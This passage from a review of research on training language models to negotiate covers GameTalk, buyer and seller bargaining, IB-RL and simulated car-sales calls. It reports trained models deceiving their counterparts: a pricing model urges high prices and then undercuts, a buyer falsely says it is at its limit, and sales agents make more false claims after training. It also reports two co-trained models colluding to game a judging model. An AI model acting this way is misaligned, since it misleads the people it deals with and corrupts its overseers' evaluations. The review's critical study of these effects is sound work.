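Here ρ is the reply's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a winning reply's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit. KL measures how far the model has moved from the original Llama, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

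Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same branches but compares replies in pairs. In the example, the losing reply forms a pair with each of the three winning ones. For a better reply *w* and a worse reply *l*, training reduces

−log σ(β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the better reply becomes more likely than it was originally and the worse one less likely. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so a win paired with a draw counts as much as a win paired with a loss.

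In STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner", the program plays several whole conversations without branching, keeps those with the highest payoffs and trains the model to imitate all its own turns in them. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 in much the same way. The model never learns directly from failed conversations, and it learns to imitate even the clumsy turns in successful ones.

### Measuring prediction, action and influence

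Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also wanted to know why a model wins, so they defined a signal for each of the three skills. All three signals are based on how likely the opponent is to choose each action at a given point in the conversation. Let *p* be the opponent's true probabilities and *q* the learner's forecast of them.

- The prediction signal is −KL(p‖q), or −Σ p · log(p/q). It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.
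- The action signal is the payoff the learner would expect if its forecast were right, rescaled so that the worst possible choice gives 0 and the best gives 1.
- The influence signal is the highest expected payoff that any choice could earn against *p*. A learner raises it by talking the opponent into behaviour that is easy to beat.

Suppose that, after some talk, the opponent will play paper with probability 0.6 and rock and scissors with probability 0.2 each. The learner forecasts 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and plays scissors. The prediction signal is about −0.02. If the forecast were right, scissors would earn 1.25 on average, paper 1 and rock 0.75, so the learner has made the best choice and the action signal is 1. Under the true probabilities, scissors earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 on average, more than any other choice, so the influence signal is 1.4.

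The three signals place limits on the learner's true expected payoff:

[action · (U_max − U_min) + U_min] − C · √(−prediction / 2) ≤ payoff ≤ influence.

U_max and U_min are the best and worst expected payoffs against the forecast, and C is the range of payoffs in the game, here 2. The upper limit holds because no choice can earn more than the best one. The lower limit is the learner's expected payoff minus an allowance for errors in the forecast. The allowance comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when the KL between them is small. In the example, the lower limit is 1.25 − 0.20 = 1.05, and the true payoff of 1.4 equals the upper limit.

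These limits hold only if the probabilities are exact. GameTalk estimates them by asking both models how likely they are to choose each action, without letting them reason first. The errors can be large. In the main rock-paper-scissors test, the model trained with GRPO averaged 1.63 points, above the supposed ceiling of 1.51 given by its influence signal.

### A bonus for influence and a bonus for prediction

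In their first experiment, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues forbade the learner to play paper, without telling the opponent. They hoped this handicap would force the learner to rely on talk instead of a fixed habit. They trained it with GRPO, either on the game's payoff alone or on the payoff plus a bonus from one of the signals.

| Training | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 34% | 49% |
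| Game payoff | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Game payoff and prediction bonus | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Game payoff and influence bonus | 56% | 28% | 16% |

The prediction bonus improved the learner's forecasts but halved its wins. One possible reason is that the bonus rewards any accurate forecast, including a forecast that the opponent will choose at random, which doesn't help the learner win.

The influence bonus also made the learner's messages terse and unnatural, such as the single word "rock". Adding a small reward from a judging model for natural-sounding messages fixed this and left the share of wins at 57%. In one conversation with the resulting model, the opponent said it would play paper. The learner replied that they should play rock, the opponent stuck to paper, and the learner won with scissors.

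A model can match the 56% win rate almost without talking, so the figure is not a reliable measure of persuasion. In a preliminary run with a much smaller penalty for moving away from the original Llama, the learner came to play scissors every time and largely ignored the conversation. It won 58% of its games, so the opponent played paper 58% of the time. The influence bonus still had some benefit, because the model trained with it lost only 16% of its games, compared with 27% for the model that always played scissors.

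### Results in three games

In the main experiment, all three training methods used the influence and naturalness bonuses, and the learner could play paper again. There were two other games. In the pricing game, two firms sell the same product for five rounds, and the firm with the lower price in a round makes all the sales. In the bargaining game, the learner plays a shop negotiating with a wholesaler over the number of units and the price per unit.

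| | Untrained | GRPO | DPO | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors: games won | 31% | 73% | 71% | 51% |
| Pricing: share of the maximum profit | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Bargaining: bargaining power | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Two firms that cooperated perfectly in the pricing game would each earn 0.5 of the maximum profit. Bargaining power is 0.5 if the two sides split the gains evenly and 1 if the learner takes them all.

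DPO was strongest in the two more complex games. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that comparing replies directly gives the model more information than GRPO's single score for each reply. STaR is an exception to their claim that all the trained models substantially outperformed the untrained one. Its bargaining power was lower than the untrained model's, and it earned less money in the pricing game, although its share of the maximum profit was slightly higher.

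Before training, the model lost an average of $334 per negotiation in the bargaining game, when it could have broken even by refusing every deal. After DPO, it made an average profit of $329, so roughly half the improvement came from no longer losing money.

The signals also give some reason to doubt that the models learned to influence their opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, GRPO more than doubled the wins, but the influence signal fell from 1.58 to 1.51 despite the bonus for raising it, while the action signal rose from 0.52 to 0.84. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the learner mostly got better at exploiting choices the opponent was already inclined to make.

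### How much of the gain is the opponent's credulity

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so a rational opponent has no reason to act on anything the learner says. It can play each action a third of the time regardless, and every strategy then wins a third of the games against it. A 73% win rate is impossible against such an opponent. The figure measures how predictable and easily misled one untrained Llama is, and how well the learner exploits it. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues correctly point out that their models earned more than an equilibrium player would, but an equilibrium player gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent in exchange for safety against a strong one.

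In the pricing game, honest talk could help both firms, since they would earn more by keeping prices high. The DPO model instead learned to urge high prices and then undercut its opponent. In one game, each unit of face cream cost $70 to make, and the most profitable price for the two firms together was $185. The opponent charged $150, $135, $140, $145 and $145 over the five rounds, and the model undercut it by $12 to $40 each round. In the last round, the model suggested that both firms charge $130, then charged $112. It earned about 65% of the maximum possible profit, and the opponent earned nothing.

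A firm that noticed the pattern after the first round could have ended the scheme by cutting its own price. A rational firm would have distrusted the talk even without noticing the pattern, because both firms know which round is the last, and each gains by undercutting in that round, whatever they have promised. They therefore have no future cooperation to protect in the fourth round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one.

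The bargaining opponent had a more basic weakness in that it could be talked into selling at a loss. In one negotiation over hiking boots, the wholesaler's cost was $40 a pair. It opened by offering ten pairs at $30, which it described as a small profit, and eventually sold fifteen pairs at $8.33, losing about $475. A buyer trained against such a seller can learn to make very low offers without learning much about persuasion.

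Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tested the models only against the opponent used in training, so their results do not show that the strategies transfer to new counterparts. They acknowledge that the strategies have not been tested on people. Wang and colleagues' experiments with IB-RL give direct evidence that training with a fixed counterpart can cause overfitting.

### A buyer rewarded for the price it pays

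In April 2026, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer to haggle with a seller over real Amazon products. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The program intercepted any offer from the seller that was below cost, which removed the easiest way for the buyer to exploit the seller.

The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

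R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

A bottle of cologne, for example, had a list price of $70, a cost of $23.24 and a budget of $56. A deal at $56 earns the buyer nothing, and a deal at $30 earns 26 / 32.76 = 0.79. If the cost exceeds the budget, every deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away, which earns zero. Offering more than the budget or breaking the required format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. All of these rewards are calculated without a judging model.

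The buyer trained with GRPO for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, and its behaviour went through four phases. In the first 12 rounds, it learned to open with much lower offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were too low, and the seller refused so often that the share of successful negotiations fell to its lowest point. By round 30, the buyer had raised its opening offers a little and the success rate had recovered. Its opening offers then fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

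The researchers attribute the last phase to more sophisticated persuasion. In the cologne negotiation, for example, the untrained buyer opened at $50, then revealed its limit by offering "$56—my max budget", and the seller accepted. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and falsely said it could go no higher. The seller accepted the $30.

This conversation doesn't show that the wording mattered. The seller answered the first offer by saying it couldn't go below $30, so the buyer knew early where a deal was likely. The researchers did not replay the same offers with neutral messages, which would be needed to separate the effect of persuasion from that of well-chosen numbers.

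### Testing the buyer with an unfamiliar seller

The researchers held out 128 products for testing. They tested the buyer first with the seller it had trained against, then with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it had never bargained with.

| Buyer | Familiar seller: reward | Deals | GPT-5.4 as seller: reward | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73% | −0.27 | 61% |
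| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |

With the new seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but it was still more than double what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. This is better evidence of transfer than anything in GameTalk, because the test changes the seller's model as well as the product.

Some of the improvement over the untrained buyer has little to do with bargaining. Against GPT-5.4, the untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 32% of negotiations and lost one point each time, while the trained buyer never did. Avoiding this penalty accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.68 difference in reward, leaving 0.36 for everything else. The same calculation for the familiar seller leaves about 0.65. By this rough measure, a little over half of the bargaining skill carried over to the new seller.

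The researchers also instructed the familiar seller to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer's reward was 0.70 with the begging seller, 0.50 with the insulting one and 0.12 with the stubborn one. GPT-5.4 earned less as a buyer in all three cases. These tests change the seller's manner but not the underlying model, so they are weaker evidence than the test with GPT-5.4 of how the buyer performs against new counterparts.

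### Finding the buyer with the most money

In July 2026, several of the same researchers reversed the roles and trained the seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller had one product and three possible buyers. The buyers were frozen copies of the buyer from the April training, so they already bargained hard. The seller could send each buyer up to three messages but only seven in total, so it had to choose between learning more about the buyers and pressing one of them for a better price.

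In each negotiation, one buyer's budget was 40–55% of the list price, another's was 65–80% and the third's was 100–115%. The seller didn't know which buyer had which budget, and all three had to open with similar low offers. The seller received a reward of 1 for a sale at the list price or above, 0 for a sale at cost or no sale, and a proportional reward for prices between cost and list price. Offering to sell below cost earned −1.

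For a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, the untrained seller talked to only one buyer and accepted $19, for a reward of 0.015. The trained seller quoted each buyer the full list price in turn. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of (32.50 − 18.75) / (34.99 − 18.75) = 0.85.

The seller learned these skills in sequence over 72 training steps. It first stopped offering to sell below cost. Then it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost and with whichever buyer was easiest. It learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price only after about step 30.

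Liu and colleagues tested the seller on held-out products, first in the same kind of market and then in a changed one. The changed market had five buyers and nine messages. The buyers' budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price, and the buyers chose their own opening offers.

| Seller | Same market: reward | Sales made to richest buyer | Changed market: reward | Sales made to richest buyer |
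|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 99.5% | 0.54 | 71% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.15 | 57% | 0.06 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 38% | 0.40 | 47% |

GPT-5.1 contacted almost every buyer in the original market but still usually sold to the wrong one, so contacting buyers is not enough to identify the richest. However, the trained seller's 99.5% is partly due to the market's design. Only the richest buyer could pay more than 80% of the list price, so a seller who holds out for more than that can only sell to that buyer.

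In the changed market, where buyers' budgets could be close together, the trained seller found the richest buyer much less reliably. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, so choosing whoever opened highest would have worked nearly as well. The trained seller kept its lead in reward mainly by insisting on high prices. It captured 77% of the available profit on each sale but sold in only 71% of cases, while GPT-5.1 captured 42% and sold in 95%.

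The buyers in the changed market, whom Liu and colleagues describe as diverse, came from three checkpoints of the same April training run. One of these checkpoints had also supplied the buyers for the seller's training. The test is therefore good evidence that the seller's training transfers to new budgets and a larger market, but little evidence that it transfers to new buyers.

*Learning to Sell* (September 2026) extends the approach to a seller with several substitutable products. The trained 30-billion-parameter seller matched or beat general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters. It also did well with buyer behaviour, price ranges and market sizes absent from its training.

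### When imitation held out for more and reinforcement learning gave it back

Aggressive opening offers, like the low ones the April buyer learned to make, also work for models without special training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the gains from trade and still reached a deal 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, had the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals.

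Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed, and played buyer or seller at random. The table shows how often each model reached a deal with GPT-4.1 when a profitable one was possible, followed by the model's share of the gains when it did.

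| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B as buyer | 70% / 22% | 86% / 41% | 70% / 20% |
| 8B as seller | 80% / 33% | 70% / 61% | 78% / 32% |
| 14B as buyer | 97% / 23% | 72% / 45% | 96% / 22% |
| 14B as seller | 97% / 39% | 49% / 58% | 99% / 40% |

After imitation, the models held out for better terms and in most cases reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then returned them almost to where they had started. Multiplying the deal rate by the average share of the gains a model won in completed deals gives its share of all possible gains, counting failed negotiations as zero. For the 8B seller, this rose from 26% to 43% with imitation, then fell to 25% with reinforcement learning. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped only the 14B seller, because imitation had made it so demanding that it lost half its deals.

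Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was

R = 0.5 · format + 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency + utility.

The first two terms reward correctly written commands, and the third rewards the model for not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. Utility is the model's share of the gains from a profitable deal, and zero if it makes no deal or a deal at a loss. If a seller's cost is $900 and the buyer will pay at most $850, accepting $850 earns no less reward than walking away. The reward therefore does little to discourage a model that has learned to close deals from accepting unprofitable ones. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller still agreed to a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. The April buyer, by contrast, lost a full point whenever it exceeded its budget,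 and it soon stopped doing so.

This explains the loss-making deals better than the lost gains. The utility term did reward a larger share, so the 8B seller's fall from 43% to 25% should have lowered its reward. The other terms may be part of the reason, since they could contribute 1.5 of the maximum 2.5 points whatever the price. Long haggling was also risky because a conversation that grew too long for the model earned a total reward of zero.

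The improvement from imitation also carried over to new conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini was not used in either stage of training, yet the 8B buyer's share of the gains against it rose from 11% to 36% after imitation, then fell back to 12%. The improvement was greatest in the fifth of negotiations where buyers had the lowest budgets and the least room to bargain. There, the untrained 8B buyer captured 2% of the gains and the imitation-trained one 32%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the model learned to scale its offers to the value of the product instead of memorising prices.

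In Deal or No Deal, the stages had the opposite effects. The network that imitated people gave in too easily, and reinforcement learning made it stubborn. The results differ because the models imitated different negotiators and were rewarded for different things. Lewis and colleagues' network learned from casual players on Mechanical Turk and was rewarded only for the items it won. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to open aggressively and concede slowly, so the models that copied it already had a tough style when reinforcement learning began, and the reward did not favour that style enough to preserve it.

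## Training both sides of the conversation: IB-RL

Each learner in GameTalk and the price-bargaining experiments practised with counterparts that never changed. This approach is still common. *MIMESIS* (October 2026), for example, freezes the simulated user while the assistant trains with it. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance argued that a model trained this way learns the habits of one particular counterpart and does worse with others, a problem they call the static-counterpart mismatch. Their remedy, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL), trains both speakers at once.

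### Measuring the mismatch

Let J_train be a model's average reward with its training counterpart, and J_deploy its average reward with the counterparts it meets afterwards. The mismatch is

Δ = J_train − J_deploy.

Wang and colleagues prove that this equals a covariance:

Δ = Cov(R, 1 − w).

Here R is the reward from a training conversation, and the weight w is the probability of that conversation with the later counterparts divided by its probability with the training counterpart. Conversations that will become rarer therefore have w below 1. A covariance is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low, so the mismatch is positive exactly when the model's higher rewards tended to come from conversations that will become rarer.

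For example, suppose the always-firm learner from the tone game trains against a counterpart that yields 90% of the time and later faces counterparts that yield half the time.

| Counterpart's tone | In training | Later | w | 1 − w | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 3 |
| Firm | 10% | 50% | 5 | −4 | 0 |

The learner's average payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in training and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 afterwards, a mismatch of 1.2. Because 1 − w averages zero, its covariance with the payoff is the average of payoff times 1 − w, which is 0.9 × 3 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0 × (−4), or again about 1.2.

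The formula restates the gap and can't predict its size for a new model. It also holds only if the training counterpart has some chance of giving every reply that a later counterpart might give, a condition that Wang and colleagues state the wrong way round. If the training counterpart always yielded, all the learner's payoffs in training would be 3 and the covariance would be zero, although the true loss would be 1.5. Language models that pick words at random meet the condition in principle, but the learner still learns almost nothing from a reply that almost never occurs in training.

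### Two learners in one conversation

Before IB-RL, Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, trained programs that handle users' requests together with simulated users, because a realistic simulated user is hard to build in advance. IB-RL applies this approach to language models whose goals conflict. It uses a separate model for each speaker, whereas in ordinary self-play one model plays both roles, so an update that makes the buyer tougher also changes the seller.

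The two models share only their conversations, and each has its own reward and updates. The GRPO calculation compares a model's reward only with the same role's rewards in other conversations about the same scenario. A mask marks which words each model wrote, so that neither learns from the other's words.

In this hypothetical example, A and B play the earlier Deal or No Deal game, with three books, three hats and a ball, four times. The scores below are possible in that game, and the credits follow from them.

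| Conversation | A's score | B's score | Credit for A's words | Credit for B's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | +0.97 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.00 | +1.10 |
| 3 (no deal) | 0 | 0 | −1.62 | −1.46 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | +0.65 | +0.73 |

The first conversation makes A's words more likely and B's less likely. Both models learn to avoid what they did in the third.

When both sides change at once, a tactic that used to work may stop working, and the pair can settle into habits that suit only each other. Lanctot and colleagues measured the second problem in 2017 with a laser tag game. They trained pairs of agents several times under identical conditions, then swapped partners between the runs. The swapped pairs scored 34% to 72% less than the original pairs, depending on the map. When the agents trained against mixtures of strategies instead, the drop was 6% to 15%.

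Wang and colleagues guard against both problems by keeping older versions of each model, which no longer learn, as extra opponents. In their sales experiment, both sides used their latest versions 70% of the time. The latest sales agent met an older customer 20% of the time, and the latest customer met an older sales agent in the remaining 10%. They also updated the customer model half as often as the sales agent and with a learning rate one tenth as large, so the sales agent trained against a customer that changed slowly.

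### Deal or No Deal with unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters to play Deal or No Deal, without using example conversations. They trained one model against a frozen Qwen model, one against the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two jointly with IB-RL. None of the four had trained with GLM-5.2, another large model, and the joint pair had not trained with DeepSeek either.

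The table gives the share of 1,000 test games that ended in agreement, followed by the expected value, which is the agreement rate multiplied by the model's average share of the pool's value in completed deals. An expected value of 0.50 corresponds to 5 points out of 10, with failed games counted as zero.

| Model | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
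|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against Qwen | 89.7% / 0.68 | 79.4% / 0.29 | 59.6% / 0.19 | 56.3% / 0.34 |
| Trained against DeepSeek | 86.4% / 0.53 | 88.4% / 0.52 | (training partner) | 46.2% / 0.30 |
| IB-RL, first agent | 97.4% / 0.55 | 94.8% / 0.56 | 98.4% / 0.57 | 71.9% / 0.50 |
| IB-RL, second agent | 97.4% / 0.79 | 92.9% / 0.63 | 92.7% / 0.57 | 70.6% / 0.49 |

The results for the model trained against Qwen fit the theory well. It had learned to take three quarters of the value from a weak opponent, but its expected value fell by more than half with either large model. Similarly, Yuan et al. found that practice against a fixed expert produced better results than self-play in noughts and crosses but worse results in most other games.

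The model trained against DeepSeek is an exception. It reached agreement slightly more often with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek, and its expected value was almost unchanged. By Wang and colleagues' definition, it had almost no mismatch with GLM-5.2. Training against a fixed counterpart therefore does not always cause a mismatch, and a strong counterpart seems to have prevented most of it here.

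This model did badly only with its own copy, and that test is hard to interpret. Two firm negotiators also fail to agree in the tone game, even if each would do well against other people. The joint agents fell too, from 97.4% with each other to about 71% with their own copies, because each had learned to deal with its partner's way of negotiating but not with its own. Pairing agents from separate training runs, as Lanctot and colleagues did, would have been a cleaner test of how much the joint agents depended on each other.

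The jointly trained agents reached high agreement rates without conceding more per deal. With GLM-5.2, their expected values were 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the best one-sided model. The first agent closed more deals than that model while taking the same share per deal, about 59%. The second also closed more deals, and took a larger share, 67%. With DeepSeek as the counterpart, both joint agents earned 0.57, while the model trained specifically against DeepSeek earned 0.53.

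But the second joint agent also has a mismatch. It took 81% of the pool's value in deals with its partner, and its expected value fell from 0.79 to 0.63 and 0.57 with the large models. This loss is smaller than the Qwen-trained model's but much larger than the DeepSeek-trained model's. It isn't visible in the agreement rates, which stay above 92%.

Agreement rates also overstate how close the small models are to the large ones. Without any training on the game, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 agreed with each other in only 84.4% of games, yet each earned about 0.62 on average. This was as much as the better joint agent earned with GLM-5.2 and more than either joint agent earned with DeepSeek. The large models' deals with each other were better for both sides, reaching 94% of the highest possible joint value, compared with 83% to 87% for the joint agents' deals with the large models.

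Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4-billion-parameter models. The joint agents reached agreement with GLM-5.2 in 66% and 59% of games, compared with 43% for the best one-sided model. Oddly, they agreed with each other in only 52%. A capable partner can probably reach agreement where two weak players would fail, so scores from games with a large model partly measure that model's skill.

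None of the partners was a person. The self-play model that Liao and colleagues trained on this game reached agreement less often with people than with a copy of itself.

### Selling cars by telephone

Wang and colleagues' main experiment is closer to ByteDance's business. A sales agent calls someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to add them as a contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The customer's budget and worries are private.

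Both models first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 transcripts of real calls, then trained on 3,000 invented customer profiles. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the conversations. Four fifths of the sales agent's reward came from the outcome of the call and the rest from its individual turns. The customer model was rewarded for behaving realistically and got no bonus for refusing, so the two sides were not direct opponents.

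In the test, GPT-5.5 played customers from 500 new profiles. It scored each customer's willingness, trust and patience, and updated the scores during the conversation according to written rules. For example, a direct answer to the customer's main question added 0.05 to willingness, and asking for the contact again after a clear refusal subtracted 0.12.

Each sales agent called every customer three times. The headline measure is the share of customers with whom at least one call succeeded. Wang and colleagues also give the shares with at least two successes and with three. The average of these three shares is the success rate per call, which for IB-RL is (89.6 + 63.2 + 23.8) / 3 ≈ 59%.

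| Sales agent | At least one success | Three successes | Success per call | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on transcripts only | 62.8% | 4.8% | 30% | 2.5% |
| One-sided, fine-tuned customer | 78.8% | 10.4% | 43% | 13.5% |
| One-sided, DeepSeek as customer | 84.6% | 19.6% | 53% | 9.9% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 23.8% | 59% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, untrained | 85.4% | 20.2% | 54% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, untrained | 83.6% | 15.4% | 50% | 26.8% |

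IB-RL outperforms the best one-sided agent by 5 points on the headline measure and 6 points per call. The lead is statistically significant (p = 0.002), although the test covers variation between customers and not between training runs. At 4 billion parameters, the lead was larger (53.4% against 37.2%).

### False claims

Training made the sales agents less truthful. With IB-RL, the rate of false claims rose from 2.5% to 8.5% for the larger model and from 10.3% to 28.6% for the smaller one. One-sided training also raised the larger model's rate, so the increase is not specific to joint training. The reward may be the cause, since most of it depends on whether the customer agrees. The simulated customers do not have the car's true details, so they can't catch a salesperson who misstates its mileage.

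The true rates are probably higher, because the printed audit instructions count a claim as false only if it contradicts a fact in the agent's own information. If the agent has no figure for the mileage and makes one up, the audit does not count it as false.

In a separate audit, two people read 200 calls to check whether the recorded successes were real agreements. They did not know which system had made each call or what outcome GPT-5.5 had recorded. Each reader's judgments matched the recorded outcomes in 92% of calls, and the two readers agreed with each other in 88%, so the success label is reasonably reliable. The audit did not test whether a real customer would have agreed.

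### What happens without the separation and the older opponents

To find out which parts of IB-RL mattered, Wang and colleagues removed some of them and trained the 9-billion-parameter sales agent again.

When both roles received a common reward, headline success fell from 62.8% before reinforcement learning to 38.0%, and false claims rose to 23.9%. The two models had colluded, settling into patterns that raised their shared score without improving the agent's selling. A customer model rewarded for a high joint score gains nothing by being difficult, so the sales agent never learns to handle a difficult customer. This is the same problem as the private codes in the cooperative game, except that here the patterns misled the judging model.

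Another version kept a separate reward for each role but compared all the rewards in one pool, and its success rate was 78.8%. During IB-RL training, the sales agent's rewards averaged around 0.3, while the customer's mostly lay between 0.6 and 0.85. In a common pool, an unusually good sales call with a reward of 0.4 would fall below the average, so training would discourage it.

Wang and colleagues also removed both the older opponents and the different update speeds. The sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 of the planned 90 rounds, its messages turned into repetitive templates, and the researchers stopped the run at round 39. Because they removed both safeguards at once, the experiment cannot show which one prevents the collapse.

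Even with the safeguards, the IB-RL agent's success against a fixed customer model rose early in training and then declined. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent was adapting to a changing customer instead of memorising a fixed one. The agent could equally have been forgetting what it had learned, which the older opponents are meant to prevent.

### Three fixed opponents instead of one

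Training against several fixed counterparts would be a less demanding remedy for overfitting. Wang and colleagues tried this by choosing at random among DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model for each scenario. Headline success was 64.2%, barely above the starting point and well below the 84.6% reached by training against DeepSeek alone. They suggest that what the agent learned from the other two models interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek, and conclude that training against varied counterparts does not replace training against one that changes gradually.

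This is a strong conclusion from what appears to be one run, and other research points the other way. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues improved an agent's play with people by training it with a varied group of frozen partners. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a November study of self-play in a card game, compared several mixtures of opponents. The recipe that did best against outside opponents reserved at least half of its games for fixed opponents, so it was the only one that never played mostly against its own older versions. The same pool without this minimum did worst against language models. The recipe with the minimum averaged 17.7th out of 20 in a playoff among the trained agents, so a ranking within the training group can be a poor guide to performance outside it.

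### How lifelike the simulated customer is

The sales results depend on whether GPT-5.5 refuses the way real people do, and there is reason to doubt it. Of the 500 test customers, 133 had registered their interest by accident. Only 52 of the 500 did not agree in any of their three calls with the IB-RL agent, so at least 81 of the 133 agreed at least once. Adding a contact is a small commitment, and some people might agree just to end the call, but that is still a surprisingly large share of people who had registered by accident.

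*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 text conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to selected points and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way.

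The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy. For those who did not, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones. A real customer might write "Busy" where the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained with such customers would learn to pitch too much. Telling the model that the customer could lose interest did not solve the problem, because its simulations of people who had bought then showed too much resistance.

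Wang and colleagues' test customer has explicit rules for losing patience and can hang up, so it may be more realistic than Chen's. All the sales agents faced the same simulated customers, which makes their ranking more trustworthy than their success rates. But the ranking could still favour an agent whose tactics work only on simulated customers.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained general-purpose chat assistants with different fixed simulated users, then compared the assistants in a study with 283 people that used only writing tasks. Training with a model instructed to play a user raised the assistant's score with that same simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but participants preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one in only 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred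 an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one. That assistant also did well with simulators not used in its training.

An agent can learn skills that carry over to people by training with a fixed counterpart that behaves enough like them, at least when the task is helping someone write. But in the telephone experiment, the larger sales agent learned more from an instructed DeepSeek than from a fixed customer model based on real calls. The test used GPT-5.5, which was also instructed to play a part, so it may have favoured agents that had practised with an instructed model. This would not explain IB-RL's lead, because its customer model also started from the real calls.

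## Six negotiation tasks and what transfers between them: SocialRL

In the IB-RL experiments, two large models not trained on Deal or No Deal earned about as much as the small models trained for it. How much game training can help therefore depends on how well general models already negotiate, and findings on that vary widely across recent studies.

### How general models negotiate without game training

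In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. They scored each side by its share of the "pie", the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would get by walking away. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie on average when haggling over the price of a property. In a job offer with several terms to settle, it took 46.2% and the students 53.8%, a difference not statistically significant over 40 sessions. The students had just been coached in that kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra prompts that made it track the discussion and plan each round. The property result may partly reflect the roles, because the students were always the sellers.

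Not every leading model did as well. In another job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues measured the joint value created by two negotiators of the same kind, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Pairs of students averaged 87%, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 80%.

In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues tested how much reasoning in private before answering helps a model. Each model played three games with a copy of itself, in English, German and Italian: Deal or No Deal, a game of rearranging objects on two grids until they matched, and a game of deciding which items to keep on a sinking balloon. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's average score rose from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at roughly four times the cost. Reasoning didn't help every model. A version of Llama retrained to reason scored 15.1, compared with 35.7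 for the ordinary version.

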